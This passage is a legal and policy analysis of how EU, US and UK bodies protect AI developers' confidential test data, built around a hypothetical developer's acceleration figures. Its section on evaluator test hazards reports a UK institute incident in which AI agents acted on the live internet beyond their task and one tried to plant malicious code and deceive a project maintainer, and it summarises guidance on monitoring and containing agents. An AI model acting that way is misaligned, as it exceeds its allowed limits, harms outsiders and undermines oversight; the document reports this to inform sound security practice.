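The second paragraph of Article 78 allows authorities to request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. The phrase does not set a test for what they may publish. A company cannot refuse a request from the Commission by claiming secrecy, since the article assumes that authorities will receive trade secrets. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because regulators may disclose information only where strictly necessary while a company can claim secrecy with little evidence. The post's criticism is fairer from the viewpoint of journalists and researchers, who cannot easily check whether a company's claim is justified.

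Larkmoor's lawyers could use the necessity rule to offer only the percentages in its table, which show how fast automation is growing, and withhold the chip-hours as unnecessary for judging risk. The Commission could answer that the chip-hours show whether automation increases in proportion to computing power, which matters for judging the risk of losing control of the process. The Commission's argument is probably stronger. Larkmoor would have a better case against handing over its whole log of research tasks when a summary would do.

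#### Security and deletion

Authorities must also have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures and must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Neither the American nor the British institute has a comparable legal duty to delete a developer's commercial data.

When the Commission must delete a file depends on why it asked for it, and the Commission is the first to judge when that purpose has ended. If it had asked for Larkmoor's file to check a single claim about one model, it should delete the file once it had finished the check. If it had asked for the file to track the growth of automation, it could argue that it needs the 4% figure from the first quarter for as long as it tracks the trend. The article sets no maximum period and does not require the Commission to tell the company about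 a deletion or a theft.

#### Exceptions

Most of the third paragraph concerns AI systems used by police, border and immigration authorities, so it does not affect Larkmoor. Under the fourth paragraph, authorities can still exchange information with one another and issue warnings, and any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law still applies. The AI Office could therefore warn 27 governments about a dangerous model without first asking its developer. H.R. 9363, the American bill, has no such exception. The last paragraph of Article 78 allows exchanges of information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

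### The Treaty, the staff rules and the courts

An older duty in Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union supports Article 78. It forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts, and in particular information about companies, "their business relations or their cost components". Larkmoor's chip-hours are close to a cost component in the ordinary sense of the term. Since the duty is in a treaty, the EU cannot repeal it by amending the AI Act.

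The Staff Regulations, the EU's employment rules, repeat the ban on unauthorised disclosure, and a parallel rule covers temporary and contract staff. An official who leaks can face anything from a written warning to dismissal with a reduced pension. EU law has no criminal offence for such a leak, so a prosecutor would have to use a member state's law. The Commission might first have to waive the official's immunity.

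Companies and individuals can claim damages from the EU itself. In 1973 Stanley Adams, who worked for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal practices. The Commission later passed copies of some documents to Roche, which used them to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidence, but ordered it to pay only half of his losses because it attributed the other half to his own lack of care. The ruling shows that the Treaty duty has legal force, but it came a decade after the leak, when it could do little to repair the harm.

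The following year, in AKZO Chemie v Commission (1986), the Court considered a case in which the Commission had given a company's documents to the rival that had complained about it. The Court held that before handing over documents, the Commission must decide whether they contain business secrets and give the company a chance to challenge that decision in court.

### Requests for the Commission's documents

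Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents, including companies based in the EU, a right to see documents held by the Commission. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this deadline. It must refuse if release would undermine public security, defence or international relations. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

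Both of the last two exceptions would apply to a request for Larkmoor's table. In a 2014 case brought by the German energy company EnBW, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could presume that releasing a cartel investigation file would cause both kinds of harm, without examining each document. The same presumption may apply to AI Act investigations, but no court has ruled on that. The argument for it would be weaker if the Commission held the file only for monitoring and had no investigation open.

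*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act divides information by audience. Authorities get the most sensitive documentation, companies that build products on a model get what they need, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The public therefore learns about a model partly through an authority that has seen more than it can publish, and the public's protection depends on how the authority uses what it knows.

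### The first requests for information

A request under Article 91 can cover the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and anything else needed to check its compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt the Commission to send one.

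Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed them in an interview published on 26 August.

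In that interview, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen described two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some makers of the most advanced models had to describe their cybersecurity and physical security, and how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. They also had to explain how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

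The security questions are reasonable, since they came weeks after AI agents had broken out of test environments at several laboratories. But to answer them, developers have to describe in writing how they protect their most valuable files. A full answer would show a thief which protections to get past, and the Commission may now hold several such answers.

It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them formal and legally binding, and Article 91 says that a provider "shall supply" the information. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may lawfully decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it answers falsely. In Euractiv's account, which falls between these two, companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission must send a new request before it can fine them for not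 answering.

Developers have said almost nothing in public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them, and Euractiv reported no complaint about secrecy from any of them. They may be satisfied, negotiating privately, or following legal advice to keep quiet. Mätzler described supervision before August as "very cooperative" and said the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

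The office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers. An employee of Larkmoor could use it to send the office the quarterly table without the company knowing. Article 78 would still protect the figures, because it covers any information that the authorities obtain in their work, but Larkmoor could not mark the document as confidential or explain how it counts tasks.

### A custodian that can fine

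Of the three custodians, the AI Office has the most detailed written duty of secrecy and is the only one that can use what it learns to fine the company. Article 78 protects both trade secrets and the effective enforcement of the AI Act, and a company that supplied damaging information in confidence cannot object when the Commission uses it in a case under the Act.

Developers may worry more about other uses of their information, because the Commission also enforces competition law, the Digital Services Act and other rules on technology companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act over its AI tool, Grok. The officials who enforce that Act work in the same directorate-general as the AI Office.

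Court rulings on competition law set some limits on how authorities can reuse information, and judges would probably apply similar limits to the AI Act. In Dow Benelux v Commission (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those it had stated, though it may open a new investigation to check that information. Three years later, in a case about Spanish banks, the Court added that national authorities could not use such information as evidence but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about it. So if Larkmoor's table hinted at an illegal arrangement with a cloud company, competition officials could not use the table as evidence, but they could send Larkmoor their own request for information.

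The Court also held in Orkem v Commission (1989) that the Commission can demand existing documents and factual answers from a company but cannot force it to admit an infringement. Larkmoor would have to hand over the table but could refuse to answer a question such as "Why did you break the rules?"

The power to compel disclosure also has advantages for a careful custodian. Larkmoor might never volunteer its acceleration data, since it would get little in return. The AI Office can require the same figures from Larkmoor's rivals, so no company would suffer for being the only one to share. A developer can also hold the Commission to a written purpose and challenge it in court, neither of which is possible under the British memoranda.

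The drawback of formal requests is that lawyers may supply only what is asked for. They might not mention the 500 routine jobs missing from Larkmoor's count, whereas engineers volunteering the figures to testers might have. The AI Office may therefore receive more files than the national institutes but understand each one less well.

### Larkmoor's file in three jurisdictions

The table compares the position of a developer that sends its acceleration data to each body. Entries in the American column are for a developer with an MOU unless they refer to a CRADA.

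| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Trade Secrets Act; a CRADA adds a stricter ban on disclosure | Common-law duty of confidence and civil-service rules; no statute for the institute | Article 78 of the AI Act, Article 339 of the Treaty, Staff Regulations |
| Penalty for leaking | Fine, up to a year in prison, dismissal | Dismissal and a claim for damages; up to 14 years in prison if the leak was for a foreign power | Discipline up to dismissal with a reduced pension; a claim for damages against the EU |
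| Risk from public-access requests | Low for a marked file; higher for the institute's own results | Low for the developer's file; the public interest can override the protection of the institute's own results | Low during an investigation; less certain for routine monitoring, and the public interest can override |
| Limits on use | Few inside the government | Use must fit the original purpose, but the intelligence agencies may receive the data | Requests must state a purpose; court rulings restrict reuse as evidence |
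| Deletion | No duty to delete commercial data | No duty to delete commercial data | When the purpose no longer requires the data |
| Power to compel | None | None | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

American law most strongly deters an employee from leaking Larkmoor's information to a rival, because the leaker risks prison whatever the motive. The British Act of 2023 carries the longest sentence in the table for spying for a foreign state, though American espionage laws can be at least as severe. The EU's rules give Larkmoor the strongest arguments against undisclosed reuse by other officials, provided that it reads the purpose stated in the request and objects immediately when a question goes beyond it.

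It is uncertain whether the AI Office could demand the whole table. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. As amended in July, it still exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the system that led 24% of Larkmoor's research tasks is also the one it sells to customers in Paris, the Commission can link the figure to its duty to assess the risk of losing control of that model. If Larkmoor built the system only for its own researchers, its lawyers would argue that the office has no right to ask.

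A mistake in the table would also expose Larkmoor to more legal risk in the EU than in the US. American prosecutors must show that a false statement to the government was knowing and wilful, but the European Commission can fine a company for negligently giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. Larkmoor's worldwide turnover is €4 billion, so its maximum fine would be €120 million. Its lawyers should therefore explain in the reply how the company counts routine jobs.

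## Computer security and test environments

Most of the penalties in these laws apply after a leak, when a rival may already have the figures. Preventing a leak depends on the custodian's computers and on the habits of the people who use them. The strength of protection needed depends on who would want the data and how much they would spend to get it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each describes a system that could probably withstand a certain kind of attacker. RAND wrote the scale only for model weights, so extending it to other data, as the last column below does, is a matter of judgement.

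| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Attacker's rough budget | Data for which the level is a sensible minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Nothing confidential |
| SL2 | A skilled individual looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Test results for a model already on sale |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million | Accounts for testing unreleased models |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | $10 million | Reduced-safeguard models, current safeguard designs, acceleration data |
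| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | $1 billion | Weights of the most capable models |

In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies. Even SL4 would be hard for a small institute to reach. The US institute's annual budget is about what RAND assumed an SL4 attacker would spend on one operation. AI tools have also made hacking cheaper since 2024, so the same budget now probably buys a more capable attack.

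A custodian has to protect small files differently from large ones. If a network lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to remove a terabyte of weights, and somebody may notice in that time. The thief could remove Larkmoor's table in under a second, so the limit would not protect it.

### What each protection costs the evaluation

A separate system has no connection to the office network where staff read email. An intruder who tricks an official into opening a malicious attachment then gets the official's inbox but not Larkmoor's file. Testers lose time because they must check software and results each time they move them between systems. A model on an isolated machine also cannot use the online tools available to a real attacker, so a hacking test there may understate its abilities.

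Limiting access to named people protects against insiders and stolen passwords. If each reader of a file has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of their account, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 18% with 40 readers and about 2% with four. However, so small a group may not include the colleague who would have noticed that Larkmoor had changed how it counts tasks.

Access logs record who opened a file and when. They rarely stop a theft, but they let the custodian tell the developer what the thief saw. Logging adds little work for testers, although somebody has to read the logs and protect them, since test logs may contain the unreleased model's answers.

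Encryption makes a stolen disk or backup unreadable without the key. It does not stop an intruder who has taken over the account of an official allowed to read a file, because the system decrypts the file for that account. Apart from the work of managing keys, encryption hardly affects the evaluation.

Visitors to a secure room must leave their phones outside and cannot take papers out. This prevents bulk copying, but Larkmoor's table has only nine figures, and a visitor could memorise the important ones. Analysts also cannot compare the table with other companies' figures on their own computers. Rooms for classified work must meet stricter government standards.

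When an institute tests a model on the developer's own servers, it has no copy of the model to lose, but the developer can see the institute's secret test questions. The developer could train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's score would rise with no gain in ability. The institute also has to trust that the developer is running the same model it intends to sell.

Confidential computing could ease this mutual distrust. It uses chips that keep data encrypted in memory during a calculation and give signed proof of which program is running. Larkmoor could load its weights, the institute could load its questions, and the machine would release only an agreed score. Both sides must agree on the program in advance, so a tester who sees an odd result cannot run a follow-up test without a new agreement. They must also trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly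 found flaws in such chips.

Keeping Larkmoor's quarterly file on a separate machine with four named readers and a log would hardly hinder the evaluation. Weights are harder to protect, and an institute that cannot reach SL4 is usually better off leaving them on the developer's servers.

### What the custodians disclose about their security

None of the three custodians seems to have published a security level for the systems that hold developers' material, or the results of an outside audit of those systems. A detailed description would help an attacker, but a custodian could still publish the security level it aims for and who checks it.

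The least is known about the US institute. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST said its October guidance draws on the center's experience running secure tests of advanced models and their safeguards. In that statement, NIST calls the tests secure but does not describe the machines, the people with access or the rules for deleting files.

The UK institute (AISI) has disclosed more, largely because of the incident in July 2026. In its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI said that it runs AI agents inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate the agents from its other systems. Its security team monitors network traffic, and the institute was able to cut off its staff's access to the most capable models during the emergency. The report covers test systems, but it does not cover where the institute keeps documents such as a company's safeguard designs, or who may open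 them.

The Commission has not described how it protects the AI Office's files either, but its other systems have had recent security incidents. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reported a break-in to the Commission's Amazon cloud account, months after another incident that may have exposed some staff details. The account hosted the EU's public website platform, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity response team for EU institutions. The Commission had unknowingly installed a tampered version of a security tool through its normal updates.

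A criminal group then published 350 gigabytes of stolen data. Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says* reports that the data included confidential documents and contracts, and that the theft affected up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 of them within the Commission. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. If so, separating them from the hosting service limited the damage, but confidential contracts should not have been on a web-hosting account.

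The second large attack reached internal systems. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed four days later that it was an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). The attackers used a publicly available AI tool, which Politico identified as ARTEX, a Chinese program for finding weaknesses in networks. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reported that internal applications were disrupted for about ten days.

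The Commission publicly confirmed the attack on 19 November, 28 days after detecting it and only after Politico had reported it. Its spokesman said then that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff data. The following week the Commission acknowledged that the attack had exposed names and email addresses of people using EU Academy, its training site (Kovacs 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*). It posted a general notice on the site instead of writing to each user, and the spokesman would not say whether it had fully contained the attack (Antena 3, *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*).

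No public report connects either attack to the AI Office's files. But the office had asked developers in August how they stop people from stealing their models, and it may have been holding their answers when the attackers got in. If Larkmoor had replied, it would want the Commission to tell it directly, within hours, whether the attackers could have reached its answer, but Article 78 does not require the Commission to do so.

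There also seems to be no public report of anyone stealing developers' data from the American or British institute. This is only mildly reassuring, because an institute may not notice a theft, and the published agreements do not require it to report the thefts it does notice.

### The evaluator's own tests as a hazard

If an AI agent under test can reach both the internet and a folder of developers' documents, it could send the documents out without any outside attacker. Testers often give agents such freedom on purpose, because they want to know what a model can do without restrictions.

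The UK institute's July test compared seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

By that count, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), compared with 1 of 35 (about 3%) for Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. One Mythos agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

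In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute also could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

The institute blamed several of its own choices. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and an error in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it soon enough. Nobody was watching the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual traffic until 28 July, through general monitoring. The team then stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an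 hour.

The agents did not break out of the sandbox, the closed-off environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems, and this is the most important detail for a developer worried about its secrets. Scientific American also reported that the sandbox held. The institute did not report any attempt by an agent to attack the institute's systems, or any leak of a developer's confidential material. Still, the delay of up to three days is worrying, because monitoring that missed an agent's activity for that long might also miss one small file leaving the system.

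Since then the institute has promised live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, tighter internet controls and a search of past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an outside review by METR. Tighter controls will make its tests less realistic, because a model that can reach only ten approved websites may fail at a task that a real attacker's model would complete. That seems acceptable when the alternative is letting tests affect people who have not agreed to them.

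Private testers have made comparable mistakes. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on failures in test setup and operations. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were offline.

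### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary advice for anyone who trains or tests AI agents: NIST, through its testing center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes.

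NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight of it or the operator's limits on its task. The UK incident would fit this definition, but it would not if an outsider had tricked the agent into the same actions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed.

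The ten practices cover five stages, which National Law Review summarises:

- Before a test, operators should give agents only the access they need, restrict their internet use to an approved list where possible, and write down the limits of the task. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Leaders should accept the risk before a run starts.
- During a test, operators should watch the model, its software, the machine and the network in real time, and keep the agent away from the monitors and their logs.
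- When something goes wrong, they should shut the agent down automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence.
- Before restarting, they should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- They should tell the people affected and meet their legal reporting duties. They may also report incidents and near misses voluntarily to the center and the NSA.

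The UK institute's July test would have fallen short on at least three of these points: internet access, written limits and live monitoring. The agencies published their advice almost three months after the test, so this comparison applies a later standard of good practice.

Two of the practices can conflict with a developer's need for secrecy. After an incident, the tester should keep whatever the investigation needs, which can include model weights and reasoning traces, but its agreement with the developer may require deletion when the test ends. The tester should also share timelines and transcripts with the people affected, and a transcript may reveal how an unreleased model works. A developer should settle both points in the agreement, for instance by storing the preserved evidence on its own servers, locked so that neither side can open it alone.

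The Mitiga co-founder mainly objects that the agencies wrote for testers and left out the outsiders whom tests have harmed. He is only half right, since the practices include notifying those outsiders but offer little advice on what they should do next. He also points out that the layers the agencies want monitored leave out identity, meaning the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts. A security vendor has an interest in finding such gaps, but this one matters to a custodian, which would use account records to find out who opened Larkmoor's file.

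NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, covers tests with reduced safeguards and warns against relying only on a model's instructions or built-in safeguards. It also recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

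Neither set of advice is a security standard for the institutes' own files. NIST does not seem to have published an account of how its center follows the practices it helped write.

### How to recognise good custody before sending anything

Larkmoor's security staff should ask to visit the institute, under a secrecy agreement if necessary. An institute may reasonably refuse to publish its defences, but it is a bad sign if it will not show them to the company whose data it wants. During the visit, the institute should be able to name each person who could open the file, including the technicians who run the backups, and not just refer to "the team".

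An official's requests for data also show how careful the official is. A careful official asks for the percentages first and explains what the chip-hours would add. A careless request for Larkmoor to email everything it has would put copies in at least two mail systems before anyone had thought about security.

Larkmoor should then ask the institute about its most recent incident. The UK institute found one itself, stopped it within an hour of discovery and described it publicly, including its own mistakes. An institute that claims never to have had an incident may have poor monitoring. Any institute should also be able to say when it last rehearsed a shutdown and how many hours it would take to tell Larkmoor about a theft.

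The best check is a trial run with a dummy file, clearly labelled as invented. Larkmoor could send a table in the usual format and, a month later, ask the institute to list everyone who opened it and then delete it, including from backups. If the list takes three weeks to arrive, or omits an official who mentioned the table on a call, Larkmoor should withhold the real figures until the institute has fixed the problem.

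## Testing under national-security secrecy

Larkmoor could not rely on that trial run if its file were stored on a classified system, because the list of officials who had opened the file might be secret. The American center's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. In June 2026 Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and gave the leading role to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks.

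### What classification changes

A company can show its trade secrets to anyone or publish them, but only the government can release classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, information can be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it and an authorised official judges that disclosure could damage national security. A developer's model on its own servers therefore stays an ordinary trade secret, however dangerous it is. But if the NSA tests the model, the government can classify the resulting score because it produced it.

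Anyone who reads classified information, including Larkmoor's staff, needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a reason to know it for their work. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so a cleared executive might be unable to describe a flaw to the French engineer best able to fix it. Agencies can ease the problem by writing an unclassified summary that describes the flaw but omits the method used to find it.

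The rules on disclosure are also stricter. American law punishes some leaks of classified information, including leaks about communications intelligence, with up to ten years in prison, and this can apply to anyone, not just officials. A Larkmoor executive who had read a classified score could not mention it to a customer or dispute it in public.

| | Developer's trade secret | Classified test result |
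|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The developer | The government |
| Who may read it | The developer's staff, and officials who need it for their work | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know |
| Who may publish it | The developer, at any time | Only the government |
| Does the developer see it? | Yes | Only if officials agree, and only through cleared staff |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Exemption 4 | Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information |

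Classification gives a developer's data better protection against journalists and rivals. The need-to-know rule also limits circulation inside the government, which the Trade Secrets Act hardly does. However, the developer loses control over findings about its own product.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the American institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which gave it a way to draw on secret expertise. The founding members included the Defense Department (with the NSA), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (with CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. A weapons specialist at an Energy laboratory can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, which a NIST scientist may not be able to do.

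The group's main drawback for a developer is its breadth. When a company has signed with one small civilian office, staff from four departments may examine its model. The legal form of the agreements offers little help. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were ongoing and reflected "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so the two companies' terms are probably still non-binding. At least the institute chairs the group, so the developer knows whom to ask about its data.

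### Executive Order 14409

The June order, as issued, gives the institute a smaller part. Section 3 assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the CISA director. They must consult the director of NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

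#### The classified benchmark

The three departments had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order neither defines a covered frontier model nor provides new money.

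The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took this to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share them. The text is less clear, because it assigns the determination to the director but lists sharing among the duties of all three departments. Under either reading, Larkmoor has no right to see its score, and the order's closing provisions rule out any right a company could enforce in court.

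Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and the threshold is 60%. Both numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret. Larkmoor's model completes 31 tasks, or 62%, so the director designates it. If the graders wrongly passed two of those tasks, the true score is 29, or 58%, and the model should not have been designated. Larkmoor could find the mistake only by seeing which tasks the model was marked as passing, so it could not check the result if officials told it only that the model was covered.

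#### Thirty days' access

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a company ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

Under the order, the government's access can last up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than its public release. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as running up to the public release. If Larkmoor planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly had a 90-day window.

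Under the order, access must come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These would fill several gaps in the published testing agreements, but the order leaves the details to the framework. It does not mention deletion or a duty to tell a developer about a breach.

The limit on use may matter most. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that tests Larkmoor's model for hacking ability may therefore also want that ability for its own operations. Without a limit on use, the testers could keep an attack method they discovered with the model and never tell Larkmoor.

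#### No mandatory licensing

Nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorising a compulsory licence or approval before release, but this does not limit the government's other powers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls. It then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. A developer can lawfully decline the 30-day review, but it knows that officials can use export controls against a model that alarms them.

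### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the administration has kept it private. "That doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," an official said of unclassified documents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

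On 4 August officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, including some smaller ones. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the big companies had not seen the details. Both reports could be right if the companies saw a draft but not the final version.

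The best account of the contents comes from people briefed on the meeting, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted without names. By their account:

- A covered model is one that is closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and imposes no restrictions on them after release.
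- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The logs and access limits are sound practice. The storage rule is more worrying, because it suggests officials expect to hold copies of some models instead of using them on the developers' servers. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It added that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

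Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Companies that do so expose less unfinished work, but the government has less time to act on what it finds.

Companies outside the meeting had a harder choice because they had not read the rules of the scheme they were considering joining. Smaller laboratories objected, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and Stan argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the secrecy favoured established firms. A coalition from left and right also called for the rules to be published.

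In September the framework was still private. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review because Sam Altman chose to say so. He called the process "productive".

Because the framework is unclassified, a journalist could request it from the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption for internal deliberations generally covers drafts and advice but not rules that an agency has adopted. A request to the NSA would be less likely to succeed, since a 1959 law lets it withhold information about its activities.

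### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue its evaluations and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the main points. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the government has not published any written instruction.

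The newspaper linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. It also described a struggle within the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the White House's public response, spokeswoman Liz Huston did not address the halt and called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

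Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the two men to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Both of his examples were evaluations of DeepSeek's models, for which CAISI had no company secrets to protect.

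Ro Khanna, a California Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 13 August to ask for the specific reasons for the halt, the removal of the May announcement and the loss of two directors (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to research that subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

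Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September, but Lutnick does not seem to have replied publicly. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and its general statement about the president's AI plans did not mention publication.

### What appeared after the halt

In July, however, the center and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to write exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) or carry out attacks. Khanna quoted this assessment in his letter complaining about the missing propaganda findings.

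The same month, NIST announced a platform for grading AI models in selected areas with its own test data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October Scale AI released DualChem, the chemistry test it had built with the center, which has 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to FedScoop, Scale tried it on about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The center also contributed to the October guidance on securing AI tests.

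Since June, the center does not appear to have published an evaluation of an American developer's model. Kimi K3 is a foreign model, Scale published the chemistry results itself, and the October guidance does not evaluate any model. But the Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad for the period since June.

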